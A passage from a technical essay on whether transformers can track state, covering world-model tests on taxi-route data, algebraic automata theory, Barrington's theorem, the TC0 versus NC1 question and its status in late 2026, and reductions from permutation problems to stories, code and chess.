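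The low recall of the two models trained on shortest routes is harder to interpret, because even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal detour, and the test counts that as an error. Still, their weakness affected the routes they produced. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

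These failures are consistent with the theorem. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton exactly if it accepts all and only the legal next steps after every possible history. But the accuracy figures in the table are rounded to 100%, come from typical routes, and count only the model's first choice. If a model gives an illegal turn a probability of 2%, its accuracy score doesn't change, but it can fail the compression test.

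A transformer trained on synthetic Othello games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Of eight language models given seating puzzles with three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21% on compression, where the best score was 53%.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the taxi data again, with a training method meant to encourage a compact state. The method also trains a small network to predict the transformer's final vector at the next position from its current final vector and the next symbol. In the ACA and BCB example, the vectors after AC and BC must differ. Since C follows both A and B, the small network can predict that difference only if the vectors after A and B also differ. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-symbol and next-vector predictions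 are both perfect, the final vector contains everything needed to predict future symbols.

They trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, where the original study used one. On their version of the compression test, an ordinary transformer scored 65% and the new method 71%, and both made legal first choices 100% of the time. When detours replaced three quarters of the turns, 85% of the transformer's routes were valid, compared with 95% for the new method. The theorem guarantees that the vector contains enough information, but the vector can also contain more than it needs, and the new method still gave different continuations for 29% of the pairs of routes that should have been equivalent.

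## How algebra and circuit depth sort state-tracking tasks

A network can represent only states it can compute, and how hard a state is to compute depends on how the updates combine. Each input symbol of an automaton defines a map from every state to the next state. In the light switch, the map for 1 swaps off and on, and the map for 0 leaves both unchanged. Composing the maps for the three symbols in the input 011 gives a single map, and applying it to the starting state gives the final state.

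*Bridges between Algebraic Automata Theory and Complexity Theory*, by Tesson and Thérien, describes an automaton's transformation monoid, the set of all maps on its states that input strings can produce. A monoid is a set with an associative operation for combining two elements and an identity element that changes nothing. Tracking an automaton's state amounts to solving the word problem of its transformation monoid.

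Three small worlds show how monoids differ. A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons has three maps: set to on, set to off and do nothing. Only the last press matters, and no press can undo "set to on", because that map sends both states to on and so loses the earlier one. The light switch has two maps, flip and do nothing, and flipping twice restores the original state. Every map therefore has an inverse, which makes this monoid a group. Room swaps also form a group, but the order of the swaps affects the result.

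The monoid can be much larger than the set of states. For example, the automaton that records only who is in room 2 has five states, but combining swaps gives all 120 permutations of those states. Its monoid is therefore S5, the same as for the automaton that tracks everybody.

### Circuits of constant and logarithmic depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output, which is also the number of steps the computation takes when gates work in parallel. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem requires a separate circuit for each input length n. Circuit complexity classes limit how size and depth grow with n, and AC0, TC0 and NC1 all allow only polynomial growth in size.

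AC0 circuits have constant depth and use AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Adding two binary integers is in AC0, and so is tracking the lamp. If the lamp is off at the start, it is on at the end exactly when some position holds an "on" press and no later position holds an "off" press. One layer of AND gates can check every position at once, and a single OR gate combines the results.

Parity is not in AC0, and the proof does not rest on any conjecture. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, credits it to Furst, Saxe and Sipser and, independently, to Ajtai. Furst, Saxe and Sipser fixed most of the inputs at random. A single 0 settles an AND gate, even one with a thousand inputs, and a single 1 settles an OR gate, so fixing inputs tends to simplify a shallow circuit drastically. Parity doesn't simplify this way, because it still depends on every unfixed input.

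TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Padded with constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least k inputs are 1, for any k. Exactly k inputs are 1 if this test passes for k and fails for k + 1. A circuit can check every odd k in parallel and take the OR of the results, so parity is in TC0.

NC1 limits each gate to two inputs and lets the depth grow with log n. Sam Buss showed that evaluating a Boolean formula is in NC1. NC1 contains TC0, because a small tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace each majority gate.

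Barrington's thesis sets out an argument that every finite automaton is also in NC1. A circuit turns each input symbol into its map on states, composes neighbouring pairs of maps, then composes neighbouring pairs of the results, until one map remains. A thousand swaps become 500 permutations, then 250, and after ten rounds a single one. Because the monoid is finite, a circuit of fixed size can compose any two of its elements, so the total depth is proportional to log n for an input of length n. The open question is which automata need less depth.

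### A ladder of four rungs

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts tasks by their underlying monoid M and matches each level to a kind of variable update in a program. Each level includes the levels above it in the table.

| Rung | Condition on M | Typical update | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | If xM = yM, then x = y | Define a constant once | AC0 |
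| Aperiodic | For every x there is an n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ | Overwrite a variable with a new value | AC0 |
| Solvable | Every group inside M is solvable | Add 5 to a variable, modulo a fixed number | TC0 |
| General | None | Swap two variables | NC1 |

In the first condition, xM is the set of elements that further updates can reach from x. If x can reach y and y can reach x, then xM = yM, and the condition makes x and y the same element. An R-trivial system therefore never returns to a state it has left. An example is a fire alarm that keeps ringing once somebody sets it off. The lamp is not R-trivial, since it can go from on to off and back.

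The lamp is aperiodic because repeating any press has no further effect. The light switch is not aperiodic, since repeated flips alternate between "flip" and "do nothing" and never settle. An aperiodic system cannot count modulo 2 or any larger number, which is why its tasks are in AC0.

For automata in general, AC0 includes slightly more than the aperiodic ones. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) cite the exact condition, "quasi-aperiodic", in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. For example, an automaton that decides whether its input has even length has to alternate between two states, but a circuit for inputs of length 1,000 can always output "yes". This shortcut fails in a word problem, because the input can include identity elements, which add length without changing the product.

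Counting also suffices for solvable groups more complex than parity, such as the permutations of three objects. If the objects are the corners of a triangular card, turning the card by a third of a circle rotates them, and flipping it over swaps two of them. Every permutation of the corners is an optional flip followed by a rotation of 0, 1 or 2 places. A flip reverses the direction of every later rotation, so a rotation by c places adds c to the total if the number of earlier flips is even and subtracts c if it is odd.

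Suppose the list is: turn over, rotate 1, rotate 1, turn over, rotate 2. The rotations contribute −1, −1 and +2, which add up to 0, and the number of turn-overs is even, so the card ends up as it began. A circuit can find the sign of every rotation at once by computing a parity for each position, then add the signed rotations modulo 3. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the list is.

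Barrington extended the method to every solvable group, with a number of rounds that depends on the group and not on the length of the list. The circuits need only AND gates, OR gates and gates that count modulo a fixed number. This class of circuits is called ACC0, and it lies between AC0 and TC0. If TC0 and NC1 are different, the automata in TC0 are exactly those on the solvable rung of the table or above it.

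### Factoring an automaton into resets and simple groups

The calculation for the card is a cascade of two machines. The first is a light switch that records whether the card is face up. The second is a counter modulo 3 that takes the same input and the state of the switch, and adds or subtracts accordingly. The switch does not depend on the counter, so information flows only from the switch to the counter.

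Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that such cascades can simulate every finite automaton using only two kinds of component, flip-flops and simple groups. The flip-flop is the lamp with its "on" and "off" buttons. A subgroup N is normal if gng⁻¹ is in N for every n in N and every g in the group, and a group is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity alone. The integers modulo a prime form a simple group, as do the even permutations of five or more objects.

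In algebraic terms, every finite monoid M divides an iterated wreath product of flip-flops and of simple groups that divide M. The wreath product is the cascade. One monoid divides another if the first can be obtained from part of the second by merging elements, possibly none. Without the requirement that the simple groups divide M, a cascade for an easy automaton might contain a difficult group.

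The rungs differ in the components their automata need. R-trivial automata need only a weaker flip-flop, whose single button works once. Aperiodic automata need ordinary flip-flops, and solvable ones need flip-flops and counters modulo primes. An automaton on the general rung may also need a simple group in which the order of multiplication matters. The decomposition resembles factoring a number into primes, except that an automaton can have several decompositions.

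A cascade also explains the circuit depths. The number of stages depends on the automaton and stays the same as the input grows. A circuit can compute the first component's states at all positions, then the second's, and so on. If each stage takes constant depth, so does the whole cascade.

### Why five objects differ from four

Whether a group is solvable depends on its commutators. The commutator of x and y is xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when x and y commute. All the commutators in a group, together with their products, form its commutator subgroup. A group is solvable if repeatedly taking the commutator subgroup eventually leaves only the identity.

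In the notation (1 2 3), object 1 goes to place 2, 2 goes to 3 and 3 returns to 1. Products here run from left to right. For S4, the group of all 24 permutations of four objects, the chain has three steps:

- S4 has 24 elements. A commutator contains x and its inverse and y and its inverse, so the total number of swaps is even. The commutator subgroup is A4, the 12 even permutations.
- The commutator subgroup of A4 has four elements: the identity, (1 2)(3 4), (1 3)(2 4) and (1 4)(2 3).
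- These four elements all commute with one another, so the last commutator subgroup contains only the identity.

The step from 12 elements to four is the least obvious. Four people can split into two pairs in three ways: {1,2} and {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4}, or {1,4} and {2,3}. An even permutation either leaves these three pairings in place or rotates them. Rotations of three things commute, so a commutator of two even permutations leaves all three pairings in place, and only the four listed permutations do that. Tracking four objects therefore reduces to counting modulo 2, then modulo 3, then modulo 2 twice more.

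With five objects, the chain stops shrinking at A5 and never reaches the identity. The commutator subgroup of S5 is A5, the group of 60 even permutations. The three-cycles x = (1 2 3) and y = (3 4 5) share only object 3, and their commutator is another three-cycle, (2 3 5). Renaming the objects gives every other three-cycle as a commutator, and products of three-cycles give every even permutation, so the commutator subgroup of A5 is A5 itself.

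Two three-cycles that share only one object involve five objects in total. With only four objects, any two three-cycles share at least two, and their commutator is never a three-cycle.

### An AND gate made of permutations

Barrington used these commutators to turn a logical formula into a list of permutations of five objects. The product of the list is a chosen five-cycle (a permutation that moves all five objects around in one loop) if the formula is true, and the identity, e, if it is false.

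An input variable becomes a list with one entry, the five-cycle if the variable is true and the identity e if it is false. Any five-cycle works, because renaming the objects turns any five-cycle into any other. Renaming the objects the same way in every entry of a list renames them in the product too and leaves the identity unchanged.

To negate a formula whose list gives σ for true and e for false, multiply the last entry by σ⁻¹. The product is then e when the formula is true and σ⁻¹ when it is false. Since σ⁻¹ is also a five-cycle, a renaming can change it back to σ. Neither renaming nor negation makes the list longer.

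The AND gate is where the commutator comes in. Let p and q be two formulas with a list for each, and join four lists in this order:

1. a list for p that gives (1 2 3 4 5) if p is true;
2. a list for q that gives (1 3 5 4 2) if q is true;
3. a list for p that gives the inverse of the first five-cycle, (5 4 3 2 1), if p is true;
4. a list for q that gives the inverse of the second, (2 4 5 3 1), if q is true.

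All four give e when their formula is false. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Boolean Formulas, NC1, and M-Programs*, work through the four cases:

| p | q | Products of the four lists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | e, e, e, e | e |
| False | True | e, (1 3 5 4 2), e, (2 4 5 3 1) | e |
| True | False | (1 2 3 4 5), e, (5 4 3 2 1), e | e |
| True | True | (1 2 3 4 5), (1 3 5 4 2), (5 4 3 2 1), (2 4 5 3 1) | (1 3 2 5 4) |

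If only one formula is true, its five-cycle and the inverse cancel. If both are true, the cycles don't cancel. In the last row, object 1 moves to place 2, back to 1, on to 5 and finally to 3. Object 3 ends at 2, object 2 at 5, object 5 at 4 and object 4 at 1, so the result is again a five-cycle and can serve as an input to another AND gate. An OR gate needs no separate construction, because "p or q" is the negation of "not p and not q".

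Each AND or OR gate uses two copies of each of its two input lists, so if both input lists have length t, the output list has length 4t. A formula with d levels of gates therefore becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ permutations. NC1 circuits have depth at most c log₂ n for some constant c, and copying every gate that feeds several others turns such a circuit into a formula of the same depth. The list then has at most n²ᶜ entries, which is polynomial in n.

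Cai and Lipton later found a shorter construction in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (1994). A balanced formula of depth 10 has 1,024 inputs, and Barrington's method produces about a million permutations, the square of that number. Cai and Lipton reduced the exponent from 2 to about 1.81, which gives about 280,000 permutations, ignoring constant factors.

Each permutation in Barrington's list depends on only one input bit, so writing down the list takes almost no computation. Any method for multiplying long lists of permutations in S5 therefore yields a method of about the same depth for every problem in NC1. The S5 word problem is also in NC1, by the tree of compositions, so it is NC1-complete. If a family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with counting gates could solve it, all of NC1 would be inside TC0.

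The construction also works with room swaps as the only updates. Every permutation in the list is even, and four swaps can produce any even permutation of five objects, with simpler ones padded by making the same swap twice. A formula of depth 4 becomes 256 permutations, or 1,024 swaps, which is about the length of the longest documents Lee gave to language models. A five-cycle moves everybody, so a single yes-or-no question is enough to evaluate the formula, because Ann finishes in her original room exactly when it is false.

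With four objects, the same construction fails at the third level of gates. A first-level gate outputs a commutator, which lies in A4. A gate that combines two such outputs gives one of the four permutations that preserve every division of the objects into two pairs, and a gate that combines two of those always gives the identity. The gates can reach any depth only in a non-solvable group, where the chain of commutator subgroups stops shrinking before it reaches the trivial group. Barrington showed that every such group has an NC1-complete word problem. The failure for S4 rules out only this construction, and Barrington listed as an open problem whether another method could make permutations of four objects simulate all of NC1.

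### The same memory at different depths

Circuit depth measures time, and the hierarchy of circuit classes sorts tasks by how much parallel work can shorten that time. These tasks differ little in difficulty for a machine that reads one symbol at a time, because every finite automaton needs one table lookup per symbol and a fixed amount of memory.

A task that needs more memory can even belong to an easier circuit class. A counter modulo one million needs 20 bits, but its group is solvable and the task lies in TC0. Tracking who is in room 2 is NC1-complete, even though remembering the occupant takes less than three bits.

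Merrill and colleagues ran experiments on three groups chosen to separate the size of the state from the circuit depth needed to track it. Each group has 60 elements, so recording a state takes just under six bits. The first is addition modulo 60, which is commutative. The second combines the even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5, and is solvable but not commutative. The third is A5, which is not solvable and whose word problem is NC1-complete.

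Barrington's theorem surprised complexity theorists because they had expected so little memory to be a serious handicap. In 1983, Borodin and colleagues conjectured that a machine with a fixed number of states would need an exponentially long list of instructions to determine whether most of its input bits are 1, even if it could reread the same bits many times. Barrington explained the intuition with a chimpanzee that knows a handful of symbols and cannot count. It sees one square at a time from a row of black and white squares and remembers one symbol. It seems that no reasonable list of instructions could get it to report whether most of the squares are black.

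But majority is in NC1, so a list of polynomial length exists, and five symbols are enough. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2008), Cai and Furst extended the idea to show that a machine with little more than a clock and a constant number of bits of memory can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve with polynomial memory.

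## The limit on fixed-depth transformers that compose permutations

Barrington's theorem is about circuits, so it limits transformers only if shallow circuits can compute whatever a transformer can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any transformer with log precision and a fixed number of layers has an equivalent family of TC0 circuits, so it can solve only problems in TC0.

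### One layer as a circuit

The proof relies on the vector at each position having at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. The vector therefore has at most nᶜ possible values, and a circuit can compute any function of it as a lookup table. For each possible value, one AND gate outputs 1 only when the vector has that value. For each output bit, one OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for the values that make that bit 1. With NOT gates at the inputs, the circuit has depth 3, however complicated the function is.

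A whole layer takes five steps:

1. For each pair of positions, a table gives the attention score. Two vectors have 2c log₂ n bits between them, so the table has at most n²ᶜ rows, which is still polynomial.
2. For each position, the circuit adds up its n scores.
3. A table divides each score by that total and multiplies the other position's vector by the result.
4. A second addition gives the weighted average.
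5. A table applies the layer's small network to the average and the position's previous vector.

If an addition has depth s, each layer has depth 9 + 2s. The initial vectors need one more table, so a transformer with 60 layers becomes a circuit of depth 543 + 120s. Neither term depends on n, so the depth is the same for ten swaps as for ten million.

Only the additions need counting gates. The tables work for any attention formula and any activation function, so changing either cannot remove the limit as long as the vectors stay this small.

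If one of these transformers could multiply lists of permutations in S5 correctly at every length, its circuits would put an NC1-complete problem in TC0, and the two classes would be equal. If TC0 and NC1 are different, every such transformer makes mistakes on arbitrarily long lists. If it failed at only finitely many lengths, lookup tables could correct its circuits at those lengths, and the problem would still be in TC0.

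Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that if the transformer's own operations need only logarithmic memory, its circuits are uniform, meaning that a single program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for each length. Without uniformity, the circuits for different lengths could have nothing in common, and some families of such circuits solve problems that no algorithm can. The uniform result is stronger because the limit then depends only on the weaker conjecture that the uniform versions of TC0 and NC1 differ.

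The theorem does not establish the length at which mistakes begin. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so a lookup table covering every possible value would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The circuit's size is polynomial in n only because the exponent c can be enormous. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve these problems easily when n is small, and the proof does not rule out perfect answers on a thousand swaps.

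### Relaxing the assumptions

With log precision, a vector can record a position in the input, but not the whole input. If vectors could hold n bits or more, attention could collect the entire list in one vector, and an arbitrarily powerful small network could then multiply it out in a single layer. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program relied on infinite precision. But the small network in an ordinary transformer is a short series of sums and simple functions, and extra bits help much less. David Chiang proved in 2025 that ordinary softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits is polynomial in n.

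Real models use a fixed number of bits, which restricts them further. Merrill and colleagues note that such a transformer cannot attend equally to every position in a long enough input. The smallest positive number in 16-bit half precision is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so equal weights over a hundred million positions all round to zero.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also requires constant width, because a vector of c log₂ n bits can hold only a constant number of log-precision numbers. A table for a vector of polynomial width would need exponentially many rows. But each step of an ordinary transformer is either a function of a few numbers, which a table can handle, or a sum of many, which counting gates can handle, so the same method works for polynomial width. The weights would then have to change with n, and the limit would depend on the stronger, non-uniform form of the conjecture. The limit does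 not hold for exponential width, because there are 10ⁿ lists of n swaps, and a network with one unit for each list could store the answers.

Any single model has a fixed depth, but a family of models whose depth grew in proportion to log n could combine the permutations in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, but they call the idea speculative. Some linear recurrent networks that Merrill and colleagues studied later are a partial counterexample, because they compose permutations and still allow a good deal of parallel training.

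The proof covers a single pass through the network, so it does not apply to a model that writes out reasoning steps and reads them back.

The last assumption is that the answer must be right on every list. One might hope for a transformer that fails only on a few contrived lists and gets nearly all others right. For permutations, that hope fails too, because a difficult list is easy to disguise as a random one. Take a list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, choose random permutations r₁, …, rₙ, and replace the list with

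g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ.

In the product of the new list, every r except the last cancels with its neighbouring inverse, leaving the original product times rₙ. Multiplying by rₙ⁻¹ recovers the original product. The entries of the new list are uniformly random and independent, so a transformer that is right on 60% of random lists is right on the new list with probability 60%. Repeating the procedure enough times with fresh random permutations and taking the most common answer makes the probability of error as small as one wants.

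Circuits with counting gates can do the disguising and the voting in constant depth. So if non-uniform TC0 and NC1 differ, accuracy cannot stay at any fixed level above one half, such as 60%, as random lists get longer. This argument applies to lists of arbitrary permutations from S5, but the room-swap documents contain only single swaps.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Some transformers fail on the room swaps whether or not TC0 equals NC1. In hard attention, each position copies the vector from the one position with the highest score, instead of averaging over many. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Hahn (2020) and Hao and colleagues (2022) with showing that transformers restricted to hard attention can solve only problems in AC0. A circuit can find the highest score by comparing every pair at once, and it has nothing to add up, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough.

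Parity is not in AC0, and tracking the room swaps is enough to compute it. We can encode each 1 as "Ann and Ben swap, Cara and Dev swap" and each 0 as "Ann and Ben swap, Ann and Ben swap". Ann then ends up in her original room exactly when the number of ones is even. A hard-attention transformer therefore cannot track the rooms for inputs of every length. This argument uses only four people, so it does not explain what makes five harder. It also does not apply directly to ordinary language models, whose attention computes averages.

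Other unconditional results come from counting the bits that can pass from one part of the input to another. Suppose a document lists the birthplaces of 1,000 women, then names the mother of each of 1,000 people, and ends with the question "Where was Ann's mother born?" In a one-layer transformer, the position where the answer is produced takes a weighted sum over the whole document. The birthplace list contributes a partial sum of vectors and a partial sum of weights, and neither can depend on who Ann's mother is, because that fact is elsewhere in the document.

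Those two sums must therefore determine the right answer for any of the 1,000 women. If there are 1,000 possible birthplaces, that takes 1,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9,966 bits. A single attention head with 64 16-bit numbers, plus one more for the total weight, carries 1,040 bits, so it must fail on some documents however it is trained.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended this kind of argument to deeper networks in 2024. Without assuming any conjecture about circuits, they proved a limit on transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones. For any fixed L, such a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions unless its width grows at least as fast as some power of n.

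Communication arguments establish limits on composing a few large functions, whose tables grow with the document, but the room swaps require composing many small ones. If two people each had half of a list of swaps, one could multiply out the first half and send the other the resulting permutation in seven bits. These arguments depend only on the number of bits sent, not on the work needed to produce them, so they cannot show that S5 is hard.

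### The conjecture in December 2026

For ordinary attention with log precision, the limit on composing permutations of five objects still depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. Researchers sometimes omit this assumption. For example, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Olmo Hybrid* that transformers "lack the expressive power to robustly represent state tracking tasks".

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but as of early December there was no sign of a proof or refutation of TC0 ≠ NC1. Two of the new results concern programs with logarithmic memory. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) covers OpenAI's proof that L = RL = BPL, which means random choices do not let such programs solve more problems. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) mentions William Hoza's proof that NL = UL,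 a similar result about nondeterministic programs. All these classes contain NC1, and the equalities between them have no bearing on smaller classes such as TC0.

A third result is a better reason for caution about TC0 ≠ NC1. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, satisfying a formula with three variables per clause, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √log n, which is slightly slower than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this also refutes the stronger version of the hypothesis. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, so experts can evidently be wrong about an assumption that much other work depends on. Still, the hypothesis was about the exact speed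 of very slow algorithms, and a somewhat faster one does not supply shallow circuits for composing permutations.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November is a lower bound, which is the kind of result needed here, but it applies only to circuits that add and multiply numbers. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, and the theorem shows that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. A Boolean circuit can read the individual bits of its inputs, so there may be shortcuts available to it that addition and multiplication do not allow.

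Lance Fortnow gives an example of the difference on the blog Computational Complexity. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit of depth two ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial has a fast randomised algorithm. According to Fortnow, the Boolean version of VP ≠ VNP would imply that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² cannot count the solutions to NP problems. Counting those solutions is a much harder problem than multiplying permutations, so TC0 and NC1 could still be equal even if this were proved.

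Experts disagree about how soon AI will reach Boolean classes. Fortnow wrote in December that nobody has a good approach to P versus NP and that a proof is unlikely in his lifetime. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels close.

A result about Boolean circuits did appear that month. According to a New Scientist report of 4 December, described in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), Or Zamir and Ryan Williams had noticed that an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication contained the first proof that a nontrivial problem requires Boolean circuits of more than linear size. The problem is element distinctness, which means deciding whether all the items in a list are different.

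For an input of N bits, the circuit needs at least about N(log N)^η gates, where η is an unspecified positive number. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a different kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) added a computer-checked translation to ordinary two-input gates.

This bound does not separate TC0 from NC1, because element distinctness is easy for shallow circuits. A circuit can compare the bits of every pair of items in parallel and output "all different" if each pair differs in at least one bit. A list of 1,024 items of 20 bits has 523,776 pairs, which takes about 10.5 million bit comparisons. If gates can have any number of inputs, the depth does not grow with the list, so the problem is in AC0. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a proof that some problem in NC1 needs more than a polynomial number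 of gates at every constant depth.

### How a small improvement could settle the question

A much weaker bound would also be enough, if it applied to the right problem. Suppose that TC0 and NC1 were equal. Shallow circuits could then multiply m permutations of five objects with a polynomial number of wires, say m³. Multiplying a million permutations at once would take 10¹⁸ wires. But the circuit can first multiply them in blocks of ten, which takes 100,000 blocks × 1,000 wires = 10⁸ wires and leaves 100,000 products. Five more rounds reduce these to one. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁸ wires, at six times the original depth.

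Blocks of length n^(1/6) take six rounds for any n, so the depth stays constant as the list grows. A smaller power of n adds rounds but reduces the number of wires, which can fall below n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0. In 2010, Eric Allender and Michal Koucký applied this idea to evaluating Boolean formulas, another NC1-complete problem. They showed that if, for some fixed ε > 0, circuits for this problem need at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, then TC0 and NC1 are different.

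Later rounds can also use larger blocks, because fewer products remain. In the example, using blocks of 10, then 32, then about 180, and then one final block takes only four rounds and about 3 × 10⁸ wires. If TC0 equals NC1, choosing block sizes this way gives circuits of depth d that need only about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires for some c > 1, so the exponent approaches 1 exponentially fast as the depth increases.

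Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a slightly superlinear lower bound on the number of wires in threshold circuits would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. *TC0 wires*, a page in an online collection of open problems, gives the exact condition: for every c > 1 and all sufficiently large d, some NC1-complete problem needs at least n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires at depth d.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks had already proved a bound of this form for parity in 1997, with c ≈ 2.41. It carries over to S5, because a list of permutations can encode parity. As of August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, nobody had improved on 2.41 for any NC1-complete problem. A smaller c would give a stronger bound. At depth 10 with a million inputs, the bound is only 0.2% above linear for c = 2.41, but it would be 27% above linear for c = 1.5 and about 206 times linear for c = 1.1. A better analysis of parity cannot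 bring c arbitrarily close to 1, since parity has circuits that match a bound of this form for some c.

The new bound for element distinctness would be too weak even if it held for S5. At any fixed depth, n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) eventually exceeds n times any fixed power of log n.

Cryptography also makes it harder to prove lower bounds for TC0. Many lower-bound proofs find an easily tested property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, if a standard cryptographic assumption is correct. Such a property would distinguish them, so a proof that some problem needs more than polynomial size in TC0 has to use a different kind of argument.

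### If the two classes were equal

If TC0 were proved equal to NC1, the known argument that fixed-depth transformers with log precision cannot compose permutations of five objects would no longer hold. Composing permutations of either four or five objects would then be in TC0, as would simulating any finite automaton.

Even if TC0 and NC1 were equal, it would not follow that a transformer can do the task. TC0 is an upper bound on what transformers can compute, and Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can solve every problem in it. They constructed transformers that evaluate any TC0 circuit of a given depth if the input includes a description of the circuit. If the classes were equal, one of these transformers could track the five people if the prompt also contained a suitable circuit for lists of that length, but training might never find such a solution.

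Some other limits would remain even if TC0 equaled NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal show that these transformers cannot solve every system of linear equations unless TC0 contains all problems solvable in polynomial time, which could still be false. The limits on hard attention and on composing large functions would also remain.

Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest using transformers to test the conjecture. If a model trained on an NC1-complete problem generalised perfectly to harder cases, that would hint that the problem is in TC0. The hint would be weak, because every experiment has a longest input and the theorem allows perfect answers up to any fixed length. Failure would be only weak evidence that the problem is not in TC0, because training can fail to find a solution that exists.

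## Stories, chess moves and programs that contain permutation problems

Few people need to multiply a list of permutations, so the limit on transformers matters for ordinary text and code only if tasks there contain the same problem in another form. The standard way to prove that a task does is a reduction, which rewrites any instance of problem A as an instance of problem B with the same answer. If the rewriting is easy, any method that solves B can also be used to solve A, so B is at least as hard as A.

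"Easy" here means that a constant-depth circuit can do the rewriting. The reductions below replace each permutation in a list with a fixed piece of text from a table of 120 entries, and a circuit can look up all the permutations at once. A shallow circuit for the stories, programs or chess games would therefore give a shallow circuit for the NC1-complete S5 word problem. These reductions go from permutations to stories, programs or chess games, while Li and colleagues justify studying permutations with reductions from automata and formulas to permutations.

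### Coins, variables and queens

In a story from Merrill and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and every coin except Carl's is a dime. They then trade coins in pairs. Each sentence, such as "Alice and Carl trade coins", describes a transposition, a permutation that swaps two items and leaves the rest in place.

Transpositions generate all of S5. Suppose we want everyone's coin to move to the next person in the list, and Emma's to Alice. Alice trades with Bob, then Carl, Dan and Emma. In the first trade, Bob gets her coin and she gets his, which she passes to Carl in the second trade, and so on until she has Emma's. A cycle of k people takes k − 1 trades in this way. Every permutation consists of separate cycles, so four trades are always enough for five people.

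Each permutation in a list is translated into up to four sentences, with blank lines for any that are not needed. Carl has the odd coin at the end exactly when the product of the list leaves the third object in its place. Answering that yes-or-no question is as hard as finding the whole product.

The same story can be written as a Python program with five variables standing for the five people. Each trade becomes one line, such as `a, c = c, a`, which swaps the values of `a` and `c`. Predicting what `print(c)` shows at the end requires composing all the swaps.

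Chess takes more work, because rooks and queens cannot jump over other pieces and the players take turns. Merrill and colleagues put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. A white piece goes back and forth between a1 and b1 to use up White's turns, while Black exchanges the pieces on a8 and c8 in six moves:

a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8, a6–a8.

All six moves are in straight lines, so rooks and queens can both make them, whichever pieces are on the two squares. The same pattern exchanges any other pair of the five. The rook therefore finishes on a8 exactly when the product of the permutations leaves the first object in its place.

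This proof depends on UCI notation, which chess software often uses and which gives only the source and target squares, as in "a7c7". Standard notation names the piece, as in "Rc7" for a rook or "Qc7" for a queen, so the last black move that starts with R shows where the rook is. The table lookup also stops working, because anyone writing "R" or "Q" must already know which piece is on a7. Merrill and colleagues say only that standard notation may make tracking easier. Standard notation usually omits the source square, so the reader still has to work out which square the piece left.

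A real game can reach the starting position, and the moves are legal except under the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. Tournament rules also end a game after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which allows only twelve exchanges. The theorem needs games of unlimited length, so it applies to chess without these rules.

### Overwriting and swapping

The reductions prove that some stories and programs are hard, but not that typical ones are. Merrill and colleagues claim hardness only for the worst case. Many everyday events are much easier to follow than swaps.

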